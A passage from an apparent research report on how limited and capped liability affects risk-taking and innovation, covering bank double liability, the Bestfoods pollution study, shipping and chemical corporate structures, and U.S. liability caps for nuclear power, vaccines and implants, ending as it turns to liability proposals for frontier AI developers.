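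The researchers compared banks in New York, where state-chartered banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where they had limited liability, from December 1925 to December 1932. They used only state-chartered banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System, since these followed the same rules on capital and reserves as national banks. National banks had double liability in both states, so the researchers took the gap between state and national banks in New Jersey and subtracted the same gap in New York to remove the effects of different supervisors and charter types.

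In the boom before 1929, banks with double liability did not hold significantly more cash or owners' capital than banks with limited liability. In the Depression, banks with limited liability lost deposits faster, by 2.75 percentage points every six months. *"Skin in the Game," Depositor Discipline, and Bank Risk Taking* (2018), a post by the same researchers on the New York Federal Reserve blog Liberty Street Economics, gives simpler figures for New Jersey. National banks there lost about 1.5 percent of their deposits every six months, and state-chartered banks lost 3.7 percent. At those rates, national banks would lose about 9 percent of their deposits over three years, and state-chartered banks about 20 percent.

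New Jersey's banks with limited liability also paid depositors higher interest throughout the period, and raised their rates by more in the Depression, after allowing for falling prices. The researchers take this as evidence that depositors chose to leave, since a bank that wanted to shrink would have lowered its rates. Depositors charged for the extra risk, as theory predicts voluntary creditors will. But a higher interest rate does not by itself make a bank careful. Once depositors agree on a rate, the bank pays the same whether or not it makes a reckless loan, unless they watch it and threaten to leave.

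Anderson and colleagues conclude that weaker discipline from depositors may have undermined double liability. Their results partly support this. Depositors did behave differently, and the two ratios give no sign that double liability made banks safer during the boom. But a bank can have plenty of cash and capital and still lend to people who will never repay, so these ratios miss much of the risk that double liability was meant to control.

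Both studies of the Depression found no difference in visible safety before the crash, and both found larger deposit losses at banks with limited liability. Anderson and colleagues interpret the withdrawals as depositors policing their banks. Aldunate and colleagues reply that the banks with limited liability were in worse shape, as their higher rate of distress shows, so depositors had good reason to leave. They add that deposit figures cover only the banks that survived.

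Both explanations could be partly right. In the example above, depositors lose about 17 cents on the dollar when a gamble fails under limited liability, but less than 6 cents if owners pay the full extra charge. Even if two banks had made identical loans, depositors would have more reason to run from the one with limited liability, and a run can ruin a bank that might otherwise have survived. Some of the 29 percent gap may therefore come from runs rather than greater risk-taking.

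The New England results cover the loans themselves. Runs can explain why a bank loses deposits, but not why its manager makes more fraudulent loans. The results therefore make it more likely that reckless lending explains at least part of the gap in the Depression too. But they concern a different period and a different legal change, so we cannot use them to estimate how large that part was.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Aldunate and colleagues cite work by Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson on about 40 publicly traded New York City banks between 1929 and 1933, which found that the assets of banks with limited liability were less volatile. Depositors in these banks may have been businesses and other banks that watched them closely and could move their money quickly. If so, depositors may have limited banks' risk-taking more effectively in large financial centers than in the small towns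 where most failures occurred.

### Businesses without depositors

Most companies, like Canada's income trusts, borrow much less than banks do, so their owners have more to lose before limited liability protects them. The results for banks therefore probably overstate how much risk ordinary companies take at their lenders' expense.

Accidents pose a different danger because a company can go from owing almost nothing to owing more than it has in a single day. A firm with little debt and a small chance of causing a huge disaster is like a heavily indebted bank in that others would bear much of the loss if the worst happened. But its potential victims have no deposits to withdraw, so the offsetting effect that Anderson and colleagues describe would be mostly missing. Insurers and regulators might provide some of the monitoring instead.

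In a summary of *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate suspects that double liability worked mainly through directors and managers, who typically owned large stakes in their banks. The New England study supports this, since the law there changed how much individual managers could lose. If Aldunate is right, LoPucki's proposal to make only a company's controllers liable might work nearly as well as making every shareholder liable.

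The bank studies are a poorer guide to innovation, because a bank's gambles are mostly loans, whereas other companies may gamble on new products.

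## What happens to people harmed by a company whose owners are protected?

Protecting a company's owners may harm accident victims more than it harms a bank's depositors, because victims cannot charge for risk or withdraw their money. The best evidence on whether it does comes from American factories after a 1998 Supreme Court ruling.

### A ruling that protected some parent companies more than others

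In 1978 President Carter ordered the evacuation of 900 people from around Love Canal, an old industrial dump in Niagara Falls, New York, after toxic chemicals seeped out of it. In 1980 Congress responded with the Superfund law, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up toxic sites or make the responsible companies do it, even after a plant has closed. According to figures cited by Akey and Appel, the average cleanup costs $43 million, and the one at Love Canal took 21 years and cost $400 million.

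Some polluters cannot pay, and when nobody else can either, a public fund does. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but all three filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

If the polluter is a subsidiary, its parent company may have plenty of money. Superfund makes the "owners or operators" of a site liable, but it does not specify when a parent counts as an operator. Before the Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* decision in 1998, federal appeals courts, which each cover a group of states, used three different tests for deciding this.

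| Test before 1998 | When a parent had to pay for its subsidiary's site | Example | Share of plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to control | It had the power to control the subsidiary's activities | California | 28.5% |
| Actual control | It took part in running the subsidiary, for instance from day to day | New York | 22% |
| Veil piercing | A court could disregard the subsidiary's separate legal status, for instance because of fraud | Texas | 49.5% |

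The Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests. The ruling therefore gave parents much more protection for plants in California and New York, but changed little for plants in Texas. The effect depended on the plant's location, so a parent with plants in both California and Texas gained much more protection only for the California plant.

Akey and Appel used this split for a difference-in-differences study covering 1994 to 2003. Their data come from an EPA database in which plants report how many pounds of each toxic chemical they release. The sample has 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They focused on releases into the ground, such as landfill waste and tank leaks, because Superfund cleanups usually deal with those. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, which removes the effect of a parent's general troubles or an industry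 abandoning a particular chemical.

### Pollution rose, but output did not

In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the other plants. The rise was about 17 percent where the parent was publicly traded. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals.

The ruling is the most likely cause. Pollution at the two groups of plants had followed similar paths before 1998. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, although they were in the same regions and faced the same local economies. The result also held when the researchers dropped any one court's region from the data. But with only eleven regions, it is hard to judge exactly how much of the gap could be due to chance.

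The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Plants reported no ground pollution for more than four-fifths of the chemicals they handled, and the method counts a move from zero to a few pounds as a large increase. Akey and Appel got similar results when they gave such moves less weight.

The extra pollution seems to have come from weaker pollution control. Plants must tell the EPA what they have done to reduce waste. One battery maker, for example, upgraded its conveyor system to stop losing cobalt. After the ruling, plants with newly protected parents were 15 to 17 percent less likely to report such improvements to their production processes. Cheaper practices, such as better record-keeping, did not change. These counts of reported improvements do not measure how much money the companies saved.

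Production did not detectably change. Output grew faster at the affected plants than elsewhere, but by less than one percentage point a year, which could easily be chance. Even that difference could add up to 4 or 5 percent over five years, nearly enough to explain the lower estimates of the rise in pollution. But Akey and Appel also examined each plant's cumulative output and found no effect, and employment either fell slightly or did not change. Releases into air and water, which would normally increase with production, did not clearly rise either.

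This pattern makes sense if pollution control is mostly an upfront cost. Suppose a subsidiary worth $10 million has a 2 percent chance of needing a $43 million cleanup, and equipment costing $300,000 would halve that chance. If the parent had to pay whatever the subsidiary could not, the equipment would save the group $430,000 on average, more than it costs. If the parent is protected, the equipment saves only $100,000 on average, so the parent doesn't buy it. The parent leaves production alone because neither figure depends on whether the plant makes a little more or less next month.

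The usual defense of protecting owners is that society accepts some extra risk in return for more goods, jobs and new products. In this study, the extra pollution brought no measurable increase in goods or jobs. If the fear of cleanup costs had been holding back production in California and New York, plants there should have expanded when the Court removed it. The study followed existing plants and did not measure new products or what parent companies did with the money they saved, so it could have missed other benefits.

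Parent companies seem to have gained. Share prices of companies with more of their plants in the affected regions rose by 0.8 to 1.5 percent relative to others in the week or two after the Supreme Court heard the case. They did not move when the Court announced its decision, perhaps because investors had already inferred the likely outcome from the justices' questions.

The rise in pollution came almost entirely from subsidiaries that were slower than average to pay their suppliers. This fits the theory, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Among publicly traded parents, the increase was about three times as large at those closer to financial distress. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the plants in each subgroup also differed in other ways.

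Some subsidiaries also became less able to pay. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from a base of roughly 4 percent. People harmed by these companies therefore faced more pollution and sometimes had a financially weaker company to claim from.

### Dividing a business into smaller targets

Owners can also split a business into companies that each own little. Suppose a shipping group owns ten ships worth $50 million each, and one of them causes $300 million of damage. If a single company owns the fleet, it has $500 million to pay with. If each ship belongs to its own company, the victims can collect at most $50 million, and very little if the ship sank.

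Most shipping groups now own their ships largely through single-ship companies. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) found that almost 90 percent of the companies registered as owners of larger merchant ships in 2020 owned just one. Some of these companies belong to people who have only one ship, but the typical group with at least ten ships had about 81 owning companies for every 100 ships.

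Vuillemey traced the ownership of 1,715 large ships from construction until they were scrapped or lost between 2000 and 2019. When he compared ships owned by the same group in the same month, he found that the parent was more likely to put a ship in a subsidiary if it was large, old or single-hulled, all of which make a serious accident more likely or more costly. In the three months after port inspectors detained a ship for major defects, the chance that its registered owner changed rose by 1.7 percentage points, while the chance that its ultimate owner changed rose by only 1 point. So some groups apparently kept the defective ship but moved it into a different company.

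Avoiding liability is a plausible reason for these choices, but putting each ship in its own company could also make it easier to sell or borrow against one ship at a time. Vuillemey's tests concern how groups arrange their fleets, and they do not show that one-ship companies had more spills or left more victims unpaid.

Shipping may differ from the factories in that trade may have grown because owners evaded their responsibilities. Vuillemey argues that this evasion was part of the reason transport costs fell, but he did not estimate the size of any increase in trade. He adds that importers and exporters may not have been paying the true cost of their business, in which case some of that trade would be worth less than it seems.

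Chemical companies also put dangerous work in subsidiaries far removed from the parent. Large groups often have several layers of subsidiaries, each owned by the one above. In 2013 Dow Chemical had 33 American subsidiaries in five layers. Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, studied 1,186 plants belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups between 2010 and 2019. Each additional layer between a plant and its parent was associated with 39 percent higher emissions, weighted by toxicity.

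That figure is a correlation. Lee and Bansal describe a model that gives each plant its own baseline, so the estimate comes from plants whose place in the group changed. That place usually changes when companies are bought, sold or reorganized, and a new owner may also change what the plant makes. Pollution can also affect the structure, since groups that polluted more tended to add layers over the next year or two. Lee and Bansal expect influence in both directions and say they cannot show causation. They also suggest that groups entering artificial intelligence might use layers to protect their established businesses.

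The 39 percent figure does not come from a change in law like *Bestfoods*, so it cannot show what would happen if courts made parent companies pay. It is more useful as evidence about where corporate groups keep their dirtiest plants.

Companies can also hand hazardous work to independent firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace chemicals that cause disease decades later. A small firm may have closed by the time its workers fall ill, so a large company can avoid the eventual claims by leaving the dangerous step to a small one.

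To test this, Ringleb and Wiggins studied how often small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. They link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in how often small corporations entered risky industries. According to Vuillemey, entry rose in industries where potential liability had increased, such as chemicals. But the federal government also created new workplace safety and environmental agencies in those years, and lighter rules for small firms could have attracted them to these industries too.

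In a later study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) dispute part of this account. They compared American states that adopted their own versions of Superfund at different times, some of which made polluters strictly liable. They found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases, but the effect appeared only when they allowed for the possibility that releases had influenced which states adopted it. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

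Both results can be right, since they cover different periods and laws. If dangerous work moves to existing small firms, counting new firms would miss it. The number of new companies may also be a poor measure of innovation in hazardous industries, where some companies may exist because they have few assets to lose if they are sued.

### Do other safeguards protect victims?

Defenders of limited liability reply that victims do not depend only on the owners' money, because regulators, public opinion, insurers and courts also keep companies careful. The same studies offer some evidence on each safeguard.

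**Regulation** can prevent harm before anyone has to sue. Throughout the period Akey and Appel studied, another federal law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, regulated hazardous waste at working plants. Pollution still rose, though it might have risen more without that law. Akey and Appel consider regulation an imperfect substitute for liability because regulators know less about a plant than the company does.

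Owners can sometimes choose their regulator. A ship must follow the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and some countries register foreign-owned ships for a fee but do little to check them. The share of the world's container ship tonnage under these "flags of convenience" rose from 19.6 percent in 1980 to 82.3 percent in 2019. Owners were more likely to adopt one when freight rates were low, which suggests that they wanted to cut costs. Flags of convenience can also reduce taxes and free owners from rules on hiring crews, so lax safety rules explain only part of their appeal. Other countries can still inspect foreign ships in their own ports and detain the worst.

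Lee and Bansal found a related pattern on land. When a parent company had its headquarters in a state with strict environmental policies, about 14 percent of the sites it ran directly were polluting, compared with about 34 percent of comparable sites four corporate layers below it. For parents based in lenient states, the layer made almost no difference. Strict rules may still have reduced pollution overall, but they also seem to have given parents a reason to hold polluting sites through lower-level subsidiaries.

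**Reputation** may not restrain a parent company that can't be made to pay. Publicly traded companies, which have the most public attention to fear, increased their pollution the most after *Bestfoods*. The public may also fail to connect a polluter with its parent. About 30 percent of the subsidiaries in Lee and Bansal's sample had names quite different from the parent's. In a Strategic Management Society summary, Bansal said that a longer chain of companies makes it easier for a parent "to justify its ignorance."

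Shipowners have responded to public pressure partly by hiding what they do. Most large ships end up on beaches in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where workers take them apart by hand. Several workers die each year, and toxic waste runs into the sea. In 2018 Norway's government pension fund excluded several shipping companies over the practice. Many owners now sell an old ship to a middleman, who puts it under a new flag for its last voyage. Almost no ships changed flags this way in the early 2000s, but 55 percent of the large ships scrapped in 2019 did. Most of those flew the flag of Palau, a Pacific country with fewer than 20,000 people.

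The new flag also lets the owner avoid a European Union rule, in force since the end of 2018, that requires large ships under member states' flags to go to approved recycling yards. Almost all the ships Vuillemey studied were scrapped in poor conditions, whoever owned them at the end.

**Insurance** is harder to judge because none of these studies measured how much cover companies had, but *Bestfoods* provides indirect evidence. If subsidiaries had been fully insured against cleanup costs, it would hardly have mattered whether courts could hold the parent liable, because the insurer would have paid and charged careless plants more. The ruling did change how plants behaved, so their insurance was probably far from complete.

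Courts can still make owners pay in some cases. American courts may pierce the corporate veil in cases of fraud, or when a parent runs a subsidiary so closely that the two are no longer separate in practice. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent can also be liable as a site's operator if its own employee runs the site or if it runs the site in a joint venture with the subsidiary. Lee and Bansal report that veil piercing is rarest in Great Britain and most common in Germany. French judges went further after the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, and held both the ship's operator and Total, the oil company that had chartered it, responsible for the spill.

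These exceptions depend mainly on what the parent did, and much less on whether the subsidiary could pay for the harm it might cause. Akey and Appel cite legal research finding that underfunding a subsidiary is rarely, if ever, enough by itself to pierce the veil. A parent can therefore own a poor subsidiary that does dangerous work and remain protected, as long as it doesn't get too involved in the subsidiary's affairs. The *Bestfoods* rule may even discourage parents from sending their own experts to manage a subsidiary's waste, since doing so could make the parent liable.

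Broader exceptions seem to make companies more careful. In 1997, the year before the ruling, plants in regions with the broader tests reported process improvements for 7.7 percent of their chemicals, compared with 6.1 percent elsewhere. After the Court narrowed the exceptions, plants in the regions with broader tests cut back on such improvements.

Owners can also respond to broader exceptions. Judges sometimes hold a ship's operator liable, so a group can protect itself further by having another company operate the ship. Vuillemey found that ships were 16 percentage points less likely to have the same ultimate owner and operator in the 2010s than before 1990, even when he compared the same ships and the same groups over time.

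## Did liability limits for particular industries bring more innovation?

*Bestfoods* made it easier for parent companies to protect their own assets, but the subsidiary that polluted still owed the full cost of the cleanup. Several American laws go further and reduce what the company itself owes, even when it could pay more. These laws are closer to a liability cap for AI developers than anything in the history of limited liability.

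| Law | Whom it protects | What it limits | What injured people get in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Reactor owners | Total payments for one accident | Money from required insurance and a common industry fund |
| State malpractice caps, many from the 1980s | Doctors and hospitals | Damages for pain and suffering | Nothing |
| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, 1986 | Makers of childhood vaccines | Lawsuits over side effects | Fixed payments, without having to prove fault |
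| General Aviation Revitalization Act, 1994 | Makers of small aircraft | Lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old | Nothing |
| Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, 1998 | Suppliers of materials for medical implants | Lawsuits over finished implants | Nothing new, but they can still sue the implant maker |

Only the nuclear and malpractice laws cap payments. The vaccine and aircraft laws give companies immunity from some claims. The implant law is a safe harbor, because suppliers keep their protection only if they take no part in designing or making the implant.

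### Nuclear power

Congress expected the Price-Anderson Act to protect a new industry for about ten years but has kept renewing it. According to *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990), the limit for one accident was $560 million from 1959 to 1982 and grew to $7 billion after Congress amended the act in 1988. The NRC now puts the pool of money for victims at more than $16 billion.

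A limit like this is a subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to buy insurance against accidents that exceed it. An executive of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, told senators in 2002 that it was not a subsidy, since electricity prices included the cost of the coverage. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the magazine Regulation (2002) that the coverage leaves out the largest accidents. He also rejected the argument that there is no subsidy until an accident exceeds the limit. He wrote that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

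Dubin and Rothwell used premiums for the first $160 million of coverage to infer how much insurers expected to pay for smaller accidents, and took the probability of a worst-case loss from the nuclear regulator. They fitted a curve to these estimates to calculate the average cost of accidents above the limit. They put the subsidy at $60 million a year for each reactor before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 amendments. By these figures, raising the limit more than twelvefold removed less than two-thirds of the subsidy, which implies that much of the expected harm came from accidents costing more than $7 billion.

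Eight years later, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts. They concluded that the original estimates were four to ten times too high, which would make the later subsidy $2.2 million to $5.5 million a year per reactor.

Heyes now warns against relying on either estimate, including his own. Both assume that insurers know the odds of an accident and price their policies to match, but large reactor accidents are so rare that nobody knows those odds. He wrote that he knew of no other formal attempts to measure the subsidy. When a Canadian court considered a similar cap in the 1990s, an expert witness relied on Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million estimate and said it came to roughly half the capital cost of a reactor.

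During the debate over renewing the act, Vice President Dick Cheney said that without it nobody would invest in nuclear plants. The corrected estimate seems too small to explain that. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so $5.5 million is less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Investors may fear a ruinous accident more than its average cost suggests, or think accidents are more likely than insurance prices imply. Heyes guessed that the subsidy could be between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even the low end is above both estimates for the years after 1988, and he did not show how he arrived at the range.

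He added that Cheney's claim, even if true, would not justify the cap. Supporters would also need to show that nuclear power brings benefits that investors cannot capture, which is the spillover argument for caps.

It is even less certain whether the cap led to better reactors. Every large commercial reactor in the United States has the same protection, so researchers cannot compare them with uncapped American reactors. According to Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016), nuclear development mostly stalled for several decades even though the cap and other subsidies remained in place. The cap may have helped start the industry, but it was not enough to keep companies building reactors.

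Heyes found little or no hard evidence about the cap's effect on safety either. An owner whose reactor melts down loses the reactor and its own reputation, so it has a strong reason to be careful under any liability rule. But he thought those losses would be far less than the $100 billion of damage a worst-case accident could cause. The common fund also weakens the incentive to be careful, as Legal Planet points out, because each owner's contribution does not depend on the hazards of its own plant.

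That leaves regulators responsible for much of the work of ensuring safety. In the Canadian case, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the utility Ontario Hydro still had discretion over safety under regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more on safety.

The common fund can leave victims better off than ordinary liability would, but a very large accident would exhaust it. Earth Track, which criticizes energy subsidies, calculates that liabilities from the 2011 Fukushima disaster are more than 15 times the maximum size of the American fund. It adds that reactor owners would pay their shares over about six years, and that the fund shrinks as reactors close. A similar scheme for AI would therefore need to specify who pays once the fund runs out.

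### Liability as a reason to invent safer products

Liability can also encourage innovation, because a company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to invent a safer product. The first large study of the question found that, on average, liability did encourage innovation. The business scholar Michael Porter had argued in 1990 that American product liability was so extreme and uncertain that it held innovation back.

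According to Galasso and Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2019), Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s and found that those that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research relative to their size.

Part of that relationship may come from the kind of business a company is in. A drug company, for example, does a lot of research and sells products that attract lawsuits, so it would rank high on both measures even if liability had no effect on research. An average can also hide a harmful effect on the companies with the highest liability costs.

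Changes in state law provide a better test. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) studies caps on what doctors and hospitals must pay for patients' pain and suffering. These caps do not limit compensation for lost wages or medical bills. Twenty-five states introduced or removed such a cap between 1985 and 2005, some more than once.

A cap changes which new devices doctors want to buy. Insurance covers most of what doctors owe, but a claim also takes up their time, causes them stress and hurts their reputation. Galasso and Luo cite research finding that the average American doctor spends about 11 percent of a forty-year career with an unresolved malpractice claim.

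Suppose a monitor adds $500 to the cost of an operation and cuts the chance of a claim from 2 percent to 1 percent. If a claim costs the surgeon $80,000 on average, the monitor saves her $800 per operation, so she uses it. If a cap halves the cost of a claim, the monitor saves her only $400, so she doesn't. But the cap could also lead her to adopt a riskier technique. Suppose a new technique is worth $1,000 more to her and her patient but raises the chance of a claim by 2 percentage points. Without the cap, the extra risk costs her $1,600 and she rejects the technique. With the cap, it costs her $800 and she accepts.

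In general, a doctor adopts a new product when *b* is greater than *r* × *H*, where *b* is its extra benefit after costs, *r* is the change in the chance of a claim, and *H* is what a claim costs the doctor. Lowering *H* therefore makes riskier products more attractive and safer products, for which *r* is negative, less attractive. Galasso and Luo show that the loss of safer products should outweigh the gain in riskier ones when existing treatments are risky.

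Their results fit this prediction. When a state had a cap, medical device patents by its inventors fell by about 14 percent, or about four patents a year in a typical state. The fall was largest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopedics. In dentistry and optics, it was small enough to be due to chance. Patents on measuring instruments with no medical use did not change, which makes it less likely that some other state policy caused the fall. Most of the effect appeared after five years, as expected if new devices take time to develop.

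The effect was concentrated among inventors living in the states with caps, which is surprising because device companies sell across the country. Galasso and Luo explain that practicing doctors invent many medical devices, and those doctors appear to account for a sizable part of the decline.

The lost inventions may not have been very valuable. Galasso and Luo measured a patent's importance by how often later patents cited it, and found losses in the middle of the range but no clear change among the most or least cited. Some of the missing devices may also have done more to protect doctors from lawsuits than to help patients. An earlier study that Galasso and Luo cite found that limits on malpractice liability cut medical spending on older patients with serious heart disease by 5 to 9 percent, without a substantial effect on deaths or complications.

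The caps protected the doctors who used the devices, while federal law already shielded many manufacturers from state lawsuits. The study is therefore strong evidence that customers who face liability create demand for safer products, but it doesn't measure the effect of capping manufacturers' liability.

### When suppliers walked away from implants

The clearest case of liability reducing innovation began with an artificial jaw joint. Vitek was the leading American maker of these implants in the 1980s. After the implants began to break apart inside patients, many patients sued Vitek, which filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic.

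DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the jaw implants, because each one contained about five cents' worth of its material. It faced 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states and won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost more than $40 million.

 

Other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers before the verdicts. Patients with silicone breast implants were also suing silicone suppliers, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants in 1992. DuPont also refused to supply materials for these implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

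Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier would leave instead of raising its price. Suppose the values implant makers place on a unit of plastic are spread evenly from nothing to $100. Ignoring production costs, a supplier with no risk of lawsuits earns most by charging $50, and half of the makers buy. If each sale brings an expected legal cost of $40, the best price is $70 and only 30 percent buy. Once the legal cost reaches $100, no price that a maker would pay is profitable, so the supplier leaves. Suppliers also gave up little by leaving, since the implant market was worth only 0.005 percent of what they earned from selling polymers to other industries.

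Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because failures in those products could have discouraged inventors directly. Patents on the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. They fell at every level of importance and among companies of all sizes, though less among the six largest. Applications for federal approval of the highest-risk devices also fell, by an estimated 50 percent, although that figure is less certain.

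Two further results suggest that the loss of suppliers was the main cause. American companies' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. Hospitals performed about as many implant procedures as before, so a collapse in demand is unlikely to explain the decline. As the model predicts, the suppliers' own patents on the polymers did not fall, even at DuPont.

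Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. The act lets a supplier of raw materials ask a court to dismiss a case early if it did not help design, test or produce the implant and its material was not defective. In the act's first 18 years, companies invoked it five times, and the supplier won each time.

Implant patents caught up with those on other devices four or five years after the act passed. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive. Implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers and materials and promising to cover suppliers' legal costs, so patents might have recovered without the act.

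The act probably did little to weaken incentives for safety, because it protected suppliers that did not design the implants and usually had a good defense anyway. But it can still hurt patients by making it harder to sue a supplier when the implant maker has no money, as Vitek's patients did when they sued DuPont. Before the act passed, many remaining suppliers would sell only to implant makers that could prove they had enough insurance and assets to cover any claims. This gave small companies a reason to make sure they could pay injured patients, and the act reduced suppliers' need to require that proof.

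The decline in innovation also hurt patients. Galasso and Luo put the loss at $4.1 billion a year or more, based on other researchers' estimates of the value of having one more device to choose from. They warn that the calculation is only illustrative and does not fully count the benefit of fewer faulty implants.

Lawsuits against device makers themselves had a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that companies facing lawsuits introduced fewer new products, as did other companies selling the same type of device. New products did not decline for other types of device, and patenting did not fall. Companies could have dropped useful devices, dangerous ones or both. The steady patenting suggests that the lawsuits did not stop companies from doing research.

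### Old aircraft

The General Aviation Revitalization Act instead exempts makers of small planes from liability for a plane once it is 18 years old, according to Galasso and Luo's 2019 study. If a plane built in 1980 crashes in 1999, the victims' families generally cannot sue the manufacturer, though they may have a claim against a careless pilot or mechanic.

This rule only weakly rewards designing a new plane, because the protection begins so late. At a 7 percent interest rate, avoiding a $1 million payment 20 years from now is worth about $260,000 today. A manufacturer gets relief much sooner for the old planes it has already sold, whether or not it designs another.

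The relief could still help innovation indirectly if claims over old planes were using up money that a company would otherwise spend on developing new ones. But the company could also use that money to build more of its existing models, so higher aircraft production after 1994 would not by itself show that the act encouraged innovation. Researchers would need to count new designs and safety features separately.

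### Vaccines

In the early 1980s, a surge of lawsuits over side effects led many companies to stop making childhood vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on the vaccines, that pays injured people fixed amounts without requiring them to prove fault. It originally covered vaccines against polio, measles, mumps, rubella, diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough).

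Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied the fund and two policies that increased demand for hepatitis B and flu vaccines. She counted new clinical trials, which test vaccines on people, between 1983 and 1999. Across the three policies, companies started 1.2 to 1.3 more trials a year for each affected disease than they would have otherwise. Before the policies, they started about 0.5 a year. The table gives averages calculated from her counts for the vaccines the fund covered.

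| Vaccine | New trials per year, 1983–1986 | New trials per year, 1987–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Pertussis | 0.50 | 2.85 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Polio | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Average of 26 diseases that none of the policies covered | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The average number of trials a year rose by about 1.09 for the four covered vaccines and about 0.27 for the other diseases, a difference of about 0.82. This agrees with the working-paper version, Finkelstein (2003), *Health Policy and Technological Change*, which puts the fund's separate effect at 0.77 to 0.84 trials. The two policies that increased demand had about twice the effect.

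Nearly all of the fund's effect on trials came from vaccines for pertussis and for diphtheria and tetanus. Those increases partly overlap, because a trial of a combined vaccine counts once in each disease category it covers. The fund did not clearly increase trials for the other two vaccines, although it protected their makers in the same way.

Companies seem to have responded mainly by testing vaccines they had already developed. The increase in trials began about a year after the policies started, and in the first three years it came almost entirely from companies that already sold vaccines. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents. The number of approved vaccines eventually rose, by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each disease once a policy had been in place for seven years. All these results combine the three policies, so they may not hold for the fund alone.

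Finkelstein concluded that most of the research prompted by the fund was probably wasteful. Good vaccines already existed for three of the four disease categories, and nearly as many children as possible were already receiving them. A new vaccine could therefore take sales from an old one without making children much healthier. Pertussis is the likely exception, since its vaccine was the only one of the four that the Institute of Medicine listed as having high potential for improvement. The extra research cost about $20 million a year for each disease, which is small compared with the value of keeping childhood vaccines available.

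The fund may have done more good by keeping companies in the market, but Finkelstein left that benefit out of her calculations because nobody can observe how far vaccination would have fallen without the fund. Lawsuits were only one reason companies left. Danzon and Pereira found in *Vaccine Supply Effects of Regulation and Competition* that high fixed costs and competition over price and quality also drove makers out.

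Injured families gave up the chance of a large court award in return for an easier claim. The fund's payments were considerably lower than the average court award. None of these studies measured whether vaccine safety changed.

### When limits helped

The spillover argument for liability limits is strongest in cases like vaccines and implants, where liability threatened the supply of products worth far more to patients than to the companies selling them. DuPont earned a few cents from each jaw implant. Vaccine makers earned modest profits, partly because the government bought many of the doses and held prices down. These companies had little reason to accept even a small risk of expensive lawsuits, and they could not easily pass the cost of that risk on to customers.

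Surgeons, by contrast, could not easily leave their profession, but they could buy devices that made a claim less likely. Their liability created demand for safer products, and the caps reduced that demand. A limit is therefore more likely to encourage innovation when liability would otherwise make companies leave the market, and more likely to discourage it when companies or their customers can respond to liability by making or buying safer products.

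The vaccine and implant results may overstate what a liability limit would do elsewhere. Congress passed both laws after suppliers had left, so some of the later increase may have been a recovery. An industry that attracts plenty of investment has less to recover.

Only the nuclear and vaccine laws gave injured people a new source of money, and both weakened the link between a company's safety record and what it pays. All reactor owners contribute equally after an accident, and vaccine makers pay a tax instead of compensating the people their products injure. Federal regulators must approve reactors and vaccines before anyone can use them, which may make up for some of the lost incentive to prevent injuries. Researchers have not established how much, because the studies of these laws measured trials, patents and subsidies, but not injuries.

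## What would current proposals limit for frontier AI developers?

Congress protected vaccine makers and implant suppliers after lawsuits had driven companies out of those markets. Some frontier AI developers want protection before a disaster happens. OpenAI, for example, has backed an Illinois bill that would free developers from liability for certain catastrophes. Other bills would make it easier to sue developers. The effect of any of these bills depends on what developers are already liable for.

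### What an injured person can claim today

The United States has no general statute on AI liability, so ordinary tort law applies, as Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* explains. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists four kinds of claim that could follow when an AI system causes harm.

| Claim | What the injured person must show | What courts have not settled for AI |
|---|---|---|
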